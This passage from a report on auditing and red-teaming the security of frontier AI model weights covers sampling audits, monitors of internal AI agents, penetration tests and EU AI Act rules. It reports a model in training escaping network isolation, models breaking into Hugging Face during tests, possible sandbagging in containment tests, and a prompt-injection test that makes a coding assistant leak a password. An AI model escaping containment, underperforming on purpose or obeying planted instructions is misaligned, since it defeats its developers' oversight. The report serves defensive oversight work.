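According to the PCAOB, auditors accept some uncertainty from sampling because they have to weigh the time and money needed to examine all the data against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. If the uncertainty is not justified, the only alternative is to examine everything, which the PCAOB considers seldom necessary for financial accounts.

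For access to weights, the same reasoning favours checking every grant rather than a sample. Wrongly concluding that the weights are safe could be disastrous, and a full check takes little effort because the records are already digital. A simple program can check whether each of the 12,000 grants has an earlier approval from a different, authorised person. This would find all 12 lapses if the records were accurate.

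A program cannot easily judge whether the approvers paid attention. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes a similar problem with its coding tool, Claude Code. A person usually has to review any command that is not on the user's list of permitted commands before the tool runs it. Anthropic found that this review appeared to be weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious, so people stop being careful. Most users also let the tool make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

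Someone who approves legitimate requests for access to model weights all day could easily become careless, and the log would still contain a valid approval for every grant. An auditor could test for this by having the company submit a few requests with implausible justifications and counting how many the approvers refuse. People should also read a sample of the real justifications. An automated check of every grant can find missing approvals, and sampling complements it by giving some idea of how carefully approvers review requests.

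### Continuous monitoring

An annual audit in January may discover that someone read the model weights without approval the previous March. Continuous monitoring runs the same check all the time and alerts staff within minutes, perhaps before an intruder has finished copying a file of several terabytes.

An automated monitor is itself a control, so someone has to check that it works and that staff respond to its alerts. Anthropic has published figures on one such monitor, which looks for harmful actions by the company's own AI models. In February 2026, it covered at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees and raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Another model removed common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and a small sample of full transcripts, about 20 a week.

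Anthropic also reported that, in an early pilot test, the monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in one set, all 37 in another and 98% of 46 in a third. It caught all five in the most realistic set, which researchers made by altering records of real work. By the formula for clean samples, catching five out of five is compatible with a monitor that misses up to 45% of similar attacks, and catching 37 out of 37 with one that misses up to 8%. These bounds assume that the test cases resemble real attacks.

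### Samples weighted to risk

An auditor can also focus on the events most likely to go wrong. Suppose 600 of the 12,000 grants took place at night or during emergencies, and ten of the 12 lapses were among them. Checking all 600 would find all ten. A random sample of 60 from the 600 would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one lapse, compared with 6% for 60 drawn at random from all 12,000.

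The auditor could not apply the deviation rate for those 600 grants to the rest of the year, so the other 11,400 need a separate sample. The approach also depends on the auditor guessing correctly where the problems are. If all 12 lapses happened on ordinary weekday afternoons, a sample of night-time grants would find none of them. For a developer with good digital records, a sensible plan would be to check every grant by computer, have people examine the riskiest ones closely, and add a random sample to catch unexpected problems.

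### Access that leaves no record

All these methods fail if the list of events is incomplete. The PCAOB warns that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find sales missing from a company's accounts, for example, the auditor starts with shipping documents and checks whether each shipment was recorded as a sale.

An audit of access to model weights should start with the storage servers' records of who read the files and trace each period of access back to an approval. If the auditor instead samples grants from the approval software, nearly all of them will have an approval, because the software refuses to issue permission without one. The dangerous cases are people or programs that reached the weights without using the software, and that sample would miss them. If the servers recorded 12,130 periods of access and the approval software recorded only 12,000 grants,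 the auditor has 130 periods of access to explain.

The servers' records may be incomplete too. An administrator who can read the weights might also be able to delete the log entry for that read, so the logs should go to a separate system that this administrator cannot change. Without telling the people who run the logs, the auditor can make a few test reads and check that each one appears. Test reads won't reveal access to a forgotten backup on a server that keeps no log, so the auditor also needs the inventory of copies from the threat model.

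According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in 2026 to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used models outside their assigned work. This route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of it in April from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. An auditor who sampled only the access Anthropic had authorised could have found every item in order while the contractors kept using the models.

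### Exceptions

An "exception" here means permission a company gives to depart from a control, though auditors often use the word for a deviation they have found. An exception can be reasonable. For instance, the servers that handle customer requests have to load the weights automatically, and nobody could approve each load by hand.

Exceptions can make a clean audit misleading because they remove events from the population that auditors sample. Suppose people access model weights 12,000 times a year with approval, and automated accounts that are exempt from the approval rule read them another 88,000 times. A perfect audit result for that rule then covers only 12% of all access.

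The auditor should ask for a list of exceptions to access controls that includes who approved each one, why, when it expires and what protects the weights in the meantime. Access under an expired exception is a deviation. Access that the company excused only afterwards should also count as a deviation, because otherwise the company could excuse any lapse the auditor found. The auditor should also report how much access the exceptions cover, because a single exception for a busy account may matter more than 50 minor ones.

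In 2025, Anthropic planned to improve its metrics for resolving exceptions on time. It has not published the metrics. A count of open exceptions and their average age would give outsiders a much better idea of how far its controls apply.

### Controls without a history

An auditor can test a control's operating effectiveness only for the period in which it operated. If a developer introduced two-person approval three weeks before the end of the audit year, there might be about 700 access grants to sample. A sample of 60 with no exceptions would still give an upper bound of 4.9% on the exception rate, but only for those three weeks, when staff had just been trained and were probably being careful. The auditor has to report that the control did not exist for the rest of the year.

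Infrequent controls pose a similar problem. If a company reviews its list of authorised staff once a year, the auditor has only one event to examine, which cannot provide strong evidence that the control is reliable.

Frontier developers have many new controls because they change their systems so quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. An auditor in September could have checked the design of the expanded monitoring and its first few weeks of operation, but would have had little basis for a conclusion about the whole year.

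AUASB does not let auditors use a control's good results from an earlier period to justify less testing. If a company replaces its approval software in July, the auditor should treat the periods before and after the change as separate populations and sample both. A developer that changes its systems often would learn more from short quarterly audits than from one large annual audit, and software that checks every event would make the quarterly audits affordable.

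### Reasonable and limited assurance

Two auditors could test the same control and offer very different degrees of confidence in it. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for audits of matters other than historical financial information, distinguishes two levels of assurance.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an "acceptably low level" and gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the approval control operated effectively throughout the year." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and gives a weaker conclusion, such as "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the control did not operate effectively." The work must still raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

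Neither level corresponds to a fixed percentage. A sample that gives 95% confidence about one control does not make an audit 95% certain to be right, since the auditor may have chosen the wrong population or misunderstood the records. The auditor also draws on other evidence, such as interviews and tests of related controls.

Some work that sounds like an audit provides no assurance under this standard. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, for example, a company might ask an accountant to check 25 specific grants. The accountant reports what the records contain but does not conclude whether the control worked. Consulting also falls outside the IAASB definition, so a security firm that reviews a developer's controls and recommends improvements has not necessarily given assurance about them.

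### What the phrase leaves open

The ASL-3 standard's expectation of a "sampling-based audit" specifies none of this. The two sets of answers below are invented, but either would fit the phrase.

| Question | Undemanding audit | Demanding audit |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Requests in the approval software | Every read of every copy of the weights, including reads by automated accounts |
| Sample size | 25 | All reads by computer, and several hundred by hand |
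| Tolerable rate | 10% | No unexplained reads |
| Period | One quiet month | The whole year |
| Auditor | The company's own security team | An outside firm that did not help design the controls |
| Assurance | Limited | Reasonable |

The first audit could find no unapproved reads even if hundreds took place over the year. The second would probably find most of them. A reader told only that the company had passed a sampling-based audit could not tell which of the two audits it was.

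Anthropic's clause leaves open who does the audit. It calls for "independent" validation of the threat model and "independent" testing by red-teamers, but the word does not appear in the part about sampling, so an internal team could meet the expectation on a literal reading. The clause also leaves the audit period open. The accounting firm BDO notes that reports on operating effectiveness generally use about six months of data, so even a conventional audit may leave out half the year.

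The phrase "defined controls" also lets the company decide what the auditor will test. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the lists of required controls in its earlier policies had been "overly rigid". An auditor still needs a list of controls to test, even if Anthropic is right that such lists become outdated. If the company removes a control from its list after a month of poor results, the auditor should at least report the change. AUASB gives a similar example of an unjustified request, in which a company tries to narrow an audit because it expects an unfavourable opinion.

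Specifying these details is ordinary practice elsewhere. HUD OIG (2011), the inspector general's office of the US housing department, requires independent auditors of participants in the department's programmes to document each test's purpose, definition of an exception, population, sampling unit, confidence level, sample size and results. A developer could publish most of these details for its approval rule in one paragraph.

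### What developers have published

No frontier AI developer appears to have published a sample size or deviation rate from an audit of its controls on model weights. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had a process for investigating and fixing audit findings, but did not say how many findings there were.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable controls for protecting weights but gives no audit results for them. Some are precise enough to test easily. For example, Anthropic requires privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, so an auditor could search the logs for longer sessions. Others, such as separating networks of different sensitivity, would need much more detailed definitions before an auditor could test them.

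Some figures are probably in the private SOC 2 Type 2 reports on developers' commercial services. AUASB's similar rules require the auditor to disclose deviations found in testing, even those too minor to affect the opinion, because a small failure may matter a great deal to a particular customer.

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, since an account of how staff bypassed a control could help an attacker do the same. Totals are much less sensitive. For example, a company could announce that an outside auditor compared all 12,130 reads of its model weights with its approvals, found 12 reads without approval, and traced each to a cause the company has since fixed. A regulator or customer would learn far more from this than from a statement that the company had completed an audit, and a thief would learn almost nothing useful.

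## Red-teaming by recognised experts

Even if staff follow every control all year, a skilled attacker may find a route that no control covers. Anthropic therefore also expected, under its ASL-3 standard, periodic, independent testing by expert red-teamers who were "industry-renowned" and "recognized in competitive challenges".

### Penetration tests, red teams and bug bounties

Companies mostly invite attacks through penetration tests, red-team exercises and bug bounties, which pay people who report security flaws.

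| | Penetration test | Red team | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Defined systems | Any route to the goal that the rules allow, including staff and buildings | Systems that the company lists |
| What testers know | Often a lot, such as network diagrams | Usually what an attacker could find out, plus any agreed help | Mostly public information |
| Success | Finding exploitable weaknesses | Reaching the goal, preferably unnoticed | Reporting a valid new flaw |

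A penetration test of the software that approves access to model weights might find no flaws. A red team could ignore that software, phone the help desk and persuade someone to reset a researcher's password.

A bug bounty can attract many more people than a company could hire, but nobody has to take part. A year without reports could mean that the systems are sound, or that good hackers preferred a bounty that paid more.

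In 2025, Anthropic wrote that "world-class penetration testers and security red teamers" simulate attacks on the company through its penetration-testing and bug bounty programmes. They probe its "infrastructure and product" for weaknesses that could expose the model weights. This description does not mention offices or employees, although Anthropic's threat model includes office break-ins and the coercion of staff. The testing may have been broader than the description, but outsiders cannot tell whether it covered every route of attack the company considered important.

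### Attacks on models

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) uses "red teaming" in its other sense, to mean people or AI exploring a new system's potential risks in a structured way. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, mostly by prompt injection, or hiding instructions in text the target will read. This work makes the other models harder to hijack, but it doesn't test whether a thief could reach the servers that store them.

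The two activities overlap when testers attack the company through a model. For example, a red team might plant instructions on a web page that cause an engineer's coding assistant to send out a password. It makes sense to classify this test by its goal, which here is to obtain the weights.

Anthropic's policy was stricter about the results of tests on models than about the results of break-in tests. For tests on models, Anthropic had to demonstrate that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get dangerous help from a model. For break-in tests, the audit criterion required only a plan for the testing and for sharing the findings with management. A company whose testers reached the model weights every year could therefore satisfy that criterion, but it would be hard to argue that the company met the standard's overall aim of being highly protected.

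### Setting up a test aimed at the weights

No frontier developer appears to have published the full rules for a break-in test aimed at its model weights. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets rules for the test attacks that large banks and other financial institutions must commission on themselves. It is detailed enough to serve as a template, with some changes.

Under the EU rules, testers pursue "flags", which are key objectives in the systems that support the bank's important functions. For an AI developer, the main flag could be a dummy file with the same size, location and permissions as the real weights. The testers can then try to steal it without copying the model.

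The file may be too large to extract in full during a test. If a cap on outgoing traffic would make an attacker wait two years for the whole file, a 12-week test could extract at most about 12% of it. The developer could then declare that the testers had failed, even if nobody noticed them taking data for 12 weeks. It would be better to count the testers as successful if they send out part of the file for, say, a week without anyone stopping them.

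**Rules.** The developer and the testers agree on which routes of attack are allowed, such as deceptive emails or entering an office. Tests in a cloud company's data centre need that company's consent. The Commission forbids testers to destroy equipment without authorisation, attack systems outside the agreed scope or disclose the results. Testers also cannot coerce or bribe real employees, but they can test what a bribed employee could do by starting with an employee's access.

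**Starting access.** Different starting points represent different attackers:

| Testers start with | Attacker represented |
|---|---|
| Public information only | Criminal gang |
| A new employee's laptop and login | Gang that has infected a laptop, or a planted job candidate |
| The account of a researcher who can request the weights | Dishonest or bribed insider |
| A technician's access to a partner's data centre | Dishonest employee of a cloud company |
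| Code running in a training environment | AI model trying to escape |

Testers who start outside the developer's network may spend the whole test trying to get in and never reach the controls around the weights. The EU rules therefore let managers give stuck testers "leg-ups" in the form of information or access. For example, a tester who cannot get past the login page might receive an ordinary employee's password.

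**Secrecy.** The bank's defenders must not know about the test, because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual. A small control team of managers runs it under a code name. If a defender notices the testers, the control team has to stop the response from escalating and find a way to continue in secret. It can suspend the test if there is a risk of serious damage. An AI developer would also need someone who could stop the testers at once if they came close to the real weights.

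**Reporting and retesting.** The testers report within four weeks of the end of the attack. Within ten weeks, the defenders write their own report, and both sides replay the attack step by step. Comparing the two accounts shows which steps the defenders missed. The bank then draws up a plan that gives the cause of each weakness, the proposed fix and the people responsible. The testers must remove any backdoors they installed and securely delete the passwords they obtained.

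An AI developer should have the testers retry the same route and close variants of it before it considers a weakness fixed. If they got in through a forgotten automated account, deleting that account solves only part of the problem, because there may be others like it.

### Fame and competition results

Anthropic's wording makes it harder for a company to hire a weak team and then point to a clean result. Outsiders can check a tester's reputation, and a contest result is harder to inflate than a CV. Anthropic's current policy no longer contains this wording, but anyone writing a rule that requires good testers still has to decide how to identify them.

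The best-known hacking contests are capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams solve prepared puzzles, often over a day or a weekend. Winning one is good evidence that someone can find flaws in unfamiliar software quickly. However, contestants know that every puzzle has a solution, while an intruder in a real network doesn't know if there is a way in. Contestants also usually don't have to avoid detection. A real intruder needs patience and restraint, because setting off an alarm may waste months of work.

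Tests of AI models also include both short puzzles and long attacks, so they offer an analogy, though people may differ from models. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 separate hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the separate tasks, but only the older Opus 4.5 in the long attack. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios, but it is still a reason to be careful about inferring skill in long attacks from success on short tasks.

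Most contests are an even weaker test of whether someone can talk their way past a receptionist or get a researcher to discuss a training method. Some include live defenders or deception by phone, but Anthropic did not specify which kinds of contest count. Skill with people matters especially for protecting algorithmic secrets, because the experts RAND consulted ranked spying through people as the most serious category of threat.

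The wording could also exclude some of the best candidates. Someone who spent 15 years breaking into foreign networks for an intelligence agency would have very relevant experience but might be unable to talk about it, and so might not be recognised as an expert. On the other hand, a firm with a well-known founder could send two junior employees, and the AI developer could argue that the firm's reputation was enough.

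### How financial regulators choose testers

The EU rules closely follow TIBER-EU, the European framework for this kind of testing, and specify the testers' qualifications in much more detail than Anthropic did.

| | ASL-3 standard | EU rules for external testers |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | "Industry-renowned" | A manager with at least five years' experience and at least two testers with two years each |
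| Record | "Recognized in competitive challenges" | At least five references from earlier tests |
| Skills | "Expert" | A broad range, including writing exploits, physical entry and deceiving staff |
| Length of attack | Not specified | At least 12 weeks |
| Interval | "Periodic" | Generally three years or less |
| Outside approval of testers | Not specified | A public authority can block the choice |

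A contest winner with one year of professional experience could satisfy Anthropic's wording but would not count as one of the required testers under the EU rules. The former intelligence officer could join a team whose other members supplied the references. In exceptional circumstances, a bank can hire testers who don't meet all the criteria, but it must reduce the resulting risks and record how it did so.

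CBEST, the Bank of England's scheme for testing financial institutions, also relies on formal qualifications. Open Security Architecture's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Penetration Testing* says that the companies that do the work must be accredited. Pen Test Partners' *CBEST Red Teaming*, a sales page from one such company, says that the certified manager and specialist must each have 14,000 hours of penetration testing experience, including 4,000 at financial institutions. At about 1,750 working hours a year, that is eight years, including more than two in finance.

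Hours and references are easy to check but do not measure skill directly. Someone can run the same routine tests for eight years, and a testing company chooses which clients to offer as references. AI developers also could not copy the CBEST numbers, because hardly anyone can have spent 4,000 hours attacking frontier AI companies. A more realistic requirement would be a team with experience in long covert operations and social engineering, including at least one member who understands the computing clusters that train models.

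The EU system's bigger advantage is that the bank does not control the whole test. An outside intelligence provider proposes scenarios based on likely attackers, and the bank has to use at least three. The authority approves the scope and the plan of attack, and its staff receive weekly progress reports. A developer that chose its own testers could hire excellent ones but forbid them to attack the research cluster.

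According to the security company Blaze, financial institutions covered by the rules generally have to run a test at least every three years. An institution allowed to use its own staff as testers must hire external ones for every third test, so it could go nine years between external tests.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose an attacker as capable as the testers would succeed 30% of the time. If the developer commissions two independent tests, both will come back clean 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. The developer would need nine tests to reduce the chance of all of them coming back clean below 5%. If five such attackers each made one independent attempt, at least one would succeed 83% of the time.

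Real tests are rarely independent. A team that returns with the same methods will probably overlook the same route. The chance of two clean results is then between 49%, the figure for independent tests, and 70%, which would mean the second test adds no information. Changing the testers helps, as does giving the new team a different starting point.

A clean result can be much more informative when testers start closer to the weights. In the earlier phishing example, a forgotten automated account that could read the weights without approval raised the gang's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. Testers who started outside the company would fail at least 99% of the time whether or not the account existed. Testers who started with the engineer's login would reach the weights about 10% of the time without the account, but every time with it. On the example's assumptions, a single clean test from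 that starting point would therefore rule out the account, whereas hundreds of clean tests from outside might not.

If the red team fails to reach the weights, the report should also describe how the test ended. A team caught on the third day is good evidence that the defenders can detect an attack, while a team that runs out of time after 12 weeks, undetected on a server next to the weights, is almost evidence of the opposite.

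Banks' experience suggests that developers should be suspicious if testers find nothing. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* noted that 13 CBEST tests identified 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 each. A successful tactic may be only one step of an attack, so this doesn't mean the testers usually reached their final goals. But the institutions tested have regulators that take security seriously. If a frontier developer's testers report no successful tactics, the developer should first check what it allowed them to do.

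The same commentator called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and recommended combining them with automated testing. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) maintains that the scheme provides strong assurance. Both can be right, since strong assurance on the day of the test weakens as the network changes and attackers improve.

### How often to test

Attackers' tools improved rapidly in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of eight months the previous November. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded the faster trend.

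If the length of these tasks keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about sixfold in a year and 200-fold in three years, the longest usual gap between bank tests. The trend may not last, and a 200-fold increase in task length wouldn't make a break-in 200 times more likely. But if a bank uses all the time allowed, a single EU test can take 14 months from the first notification to the plan for fixing weaknesses, which is long enough for about three doublings.

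AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, shows how suddenly a test result can become outdated. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. The network represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, and its designers did not plant a way in. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts.

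Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and was already training Astra in August. A company that used GPT-5.6 Sol to test a similar network in July would have passed, but a newer model could have broken in within months.

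The test was easier than a real attack in important ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and a misconfigured router let the models skip part of the intended route. There were no human or AI defenders to respond to alarms. The results are good evidence that models can find routes into a well-protected network, but no evidence that they can stay hidden there for weeks. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not show a model could evade a capable security team.

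According to The Decoder, AISI found that models with published weights trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. If that gap holds, criminals may have similar tools about four months after a jump in closed models' abilities, so a developer has about that long to test its network and fix what it finds. The National Cyber Security Centre already advises organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

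Different kinds of attack suit different testing intervals. A developer could have AI models attack its networks every week and after every major change. At Zero Energy's median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, 52 weekly runs would cost less than $9,000, though the developer would also have to pay people to supervise the tests and fix the weaknesses. A yearly human red team could concentrate on deceiving staff, breaking into buildings and avoiding detection. A new data centre or a sudden improvement in attackers' models would justify bringing that team back early.

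### Testing containment with AI models

OpenAI has made this kind of testing part of its research process. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August, the company paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened and red-teamed its research environments. In guidelines published the next month, OpenAI recommended attacking these environments with versions of the models still in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also recommend testing every service a model can reach during training, such as a stored copy of web pages.

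By November, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models continuously trying to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. These goals are clear, and the testers have roughly the same abilities as the models the company wants to contain. A human team might miss a route that only a model would find, and would struggle to repeat its tests every time someone changed the network.

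The August tests did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model in training got around the network isolation through a configuration flaw and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The incident shows that a system can still have a usable gap after a company has just strengthened it and had it red-teamed. It doesn't show that the testers were incompetent, because the flaw may have appeared after the tests or been outside their scope.

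When OpenAI tests containment with its own models, it also has to interpret their failure to escape. A model might fail because the containment works, because it lacks the skill, or because it did not really try. OpenAI could check by secretly leaving known gaps in copies of the environment and counting how many the models find. If they find only two of ten planted gaps, their failure to find a real one is weak evidence that none exists.

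The models that do the testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests of their hacking ability, so a model used to attack containment needs a second barrier that works even if the model breaks the rules. These exercises are also internal tests, however skilled the models are, because OpenAI chooses the models, sets their goals and interprets the results. Independent red-teamers could use the same models under their own instructions and add the phone calls, job applications and office visits that a test inside a research cluster leaves out.

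## What laws require of developers and auditors

Legal duties are harder to remove than voluntary commitments such as the audit clause in Anthropic's policy, which the company could delete without anyone else's agreement. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that affect security at frontier developers, but much of what these laws enforce is still a standard that the developer writes for itself.

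### The EU's cybersecurity duty

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk", which mainly means the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires these companies to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't define "adequate".

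The European Commission appointed independent experts to fill in such details in a Code of Practice. Signing it is voluntary, and a company that signs can use it to show how it complies with the Act. The security rules are in the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* of July 2025.

A signatory first writes a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include outsiders without state backing, insiders and any other attackers the signatory expects. The signatory decides which others it expects, so it has to include foreign intelligence services only if it expects attacks from them. The goal must also take account of its models' current and expected capabilities.

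A developer could set a goal that covers criminal gangs and employees without access to the weights, much as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did. It could argue that this goal is complete because it covers both outsiders and insiders, even though it omits the engineers with access, who could do the most damage. An appendix to the Code partly makes up for this by calling for background checks on anyone who has or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights. The developer would have to vet those engineers, but would not have to claim that its security could stop them.

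The appendix pairs each security objective with specific measures. The ones most relevant to theft are:

| Objective | Measures |
|---|---|
| Account for every copy of the weights | An internal registry of all devices and locations that store them |
| Stop unauthorised copying | Access management, with alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
| Protect stored files and files in transit | At least 256-bit encryption, with the keys on a dedicated security chip |
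| Protect weights in use | Hardware that isolates them from the rest of the machine, "as appropriate", and measures such as limits on the rate of output |
| Restrict access | Multi-factor authentication, and a check at least every six months of which people and programs have permission |
| Guard against insiders | Background checks, staff training and periodic integrity tests |
| Stop a model from copying itself out | Isolated environments for running the model and its code |

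A company can replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same objective, if it justifies the substitution to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. An official could easily check some measures, such as by asking for the registry and the date of the last access review. Other measures do not settle harder questions, such as how low the limit on output has to be.

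The Code exempts a model if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief would have little reason to steal a worse model. But a model could be worse than the best public model at programming and better at biology. Given the Code's purpose, the exemption should not apply to that model, because stealing it would give the thief a dangerous ability they could not get from a public model.

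### Outside review and reports to the AI Office

The Code is much stricter about outside tests of models than about outside tests of security. A developer must have qualified external evaluators test a model for dangerous capabilities unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the developer has looked for evaluators and found none. For security, the Code sets an objective of independent external validation "if internal expertise is inadequate". A developer with a strong security team could decide that its own expertise is adequate and never commission an outside review.

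Expertise is the wrong test, because an expert internal team is still not independent. The appendix calls for frequent red-teaming "as appropriate", but it doesn't require outside testers, and it sets none of the detailed qualifications that EU rules require of people who test banks.

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a report on that model. The report describes the Security Goal, the security measures and how those measures meet the goal. It must also include any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires, while the public gets at most a summary. The signatory must generally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

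Signatories must also report serious incidents. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including "the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", after learning that their model's involvement led to it. The reference to the model's involvement fits a model that copies itself out better than it fits an ordinary theft. If a contractor carried the weights out on a disk, the company might argue that the model was not involved. But the brackets around "self" suggest that the drafters wanted to cover both cases, which is the more sensible reading.

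### How the RAND level disappeared

The second and third drafts of the Code named a RAND security level, but the final text does not. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) called for security "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) required companies to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent".

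| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required strength | SL3 benchmark | SL3 goal or equivalent | A goal that the company sets |
| If the company expects state attackers | Encouraged to work towards SL4 or higher | Must implement measures in line with at least SL4 | Must include them in its goal |
| Specific measures | Required | Examples | Required, unless an alternative achieves the same objective |
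| Outside security reviews | Frequent, by an accredited third party | Regular, by an independent party, as necessary | Regular, as appropriate, if internal expertise is inadequate |
| Algorithmic secrets | Covered | Covered | Not mentioned in the security commitment |

The third draft changed "benchmark" to "goal", which replaced RAND's list of measures with its aim of stopping a class of attacker. The drafters explained that they had received complaints about overly prescriptive measures, so they set the result and let companies choose how to achieve it. The final Code restores the list of measures as the default but lets the company choose the result.

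The Code now mentions RAND only in the rules for the report to the AI Office, where it cites RAND's 2024 study as an example of guidance that a company might compare its security with. A company can therefore sign the Code without claiming to meet any RAND security level.

Dropping the level was reasonable in that RAND's benchmarks are worded too loosely for most audits, but the third draft had already avoided much of this problem by using the goal instead of the benchmark. Without a common minimum, two signatories can both meet their Security Goals even if one stops only small criminal groups and the other stops most state operations.

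Dropping explicit protection for algorithmic secrets is harder to defend. The third draft covered any information critical to training a model, including algorithmic insights, training data and code. The final appendix protects "model parameters" by name. Some of its general measures, such as email filtering and software updates, also help protect algorithmic secrets, but signatories do not have to keep a list of those secrets or limit who knows them.

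### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it can request technical documents, run evaluations and demand corrective steps. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation and has launched a whistleblower tool.

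The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", in which officials and the company discuss open questions, and that it may use its formal powers if the dialogue does not resolve its concerns.

The European Commission's AI Office used those powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on 26 August. The requests came a few weeks after the incidents in which AI models broke into other companies' systems.

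According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent two kinds of request. In the first, it asked companies about safety, outside evaluations, the monitoring of models after release, and security, including how they protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats. The Commission has not named the recipients of these requests, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second kind went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. News reports sometimes conflate the two, giving the false impression that the AI Office asked all of these companies about their security.

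Each request must give a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Exaggerating in a reply is therefore riskier than on a company website. For example, a developer that tells the AI Office that two people approve every request to read its weights could be fined if there are exceptions.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. That power is better suited to testing what a model can do than whether someone could steal it. To judge the company's defences against theft, officials would need its internal security records and people who can interpret them.

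Staffing may be the tightest limit on enforcement. Agence Europe reported, before the enforcement powers took effect, that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 worked on safety and none were in the earlier count, the office would have 78 safety staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security rules had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone, along with higher pay and faster hiring.

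These experts also worried about how many companies regulators would have to supervise. They wrote the rules for about five to 15 developers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. A small office can study 15 security reports closely, but if it received hundreds, it would mostly have to trust what companies wrote.

### Models that stay inside the company

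Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the AI Act may not cover a model that a developer trains and uses only for its own research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market under its own name, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. A developer that never does this may never come under the duty to secure the model.

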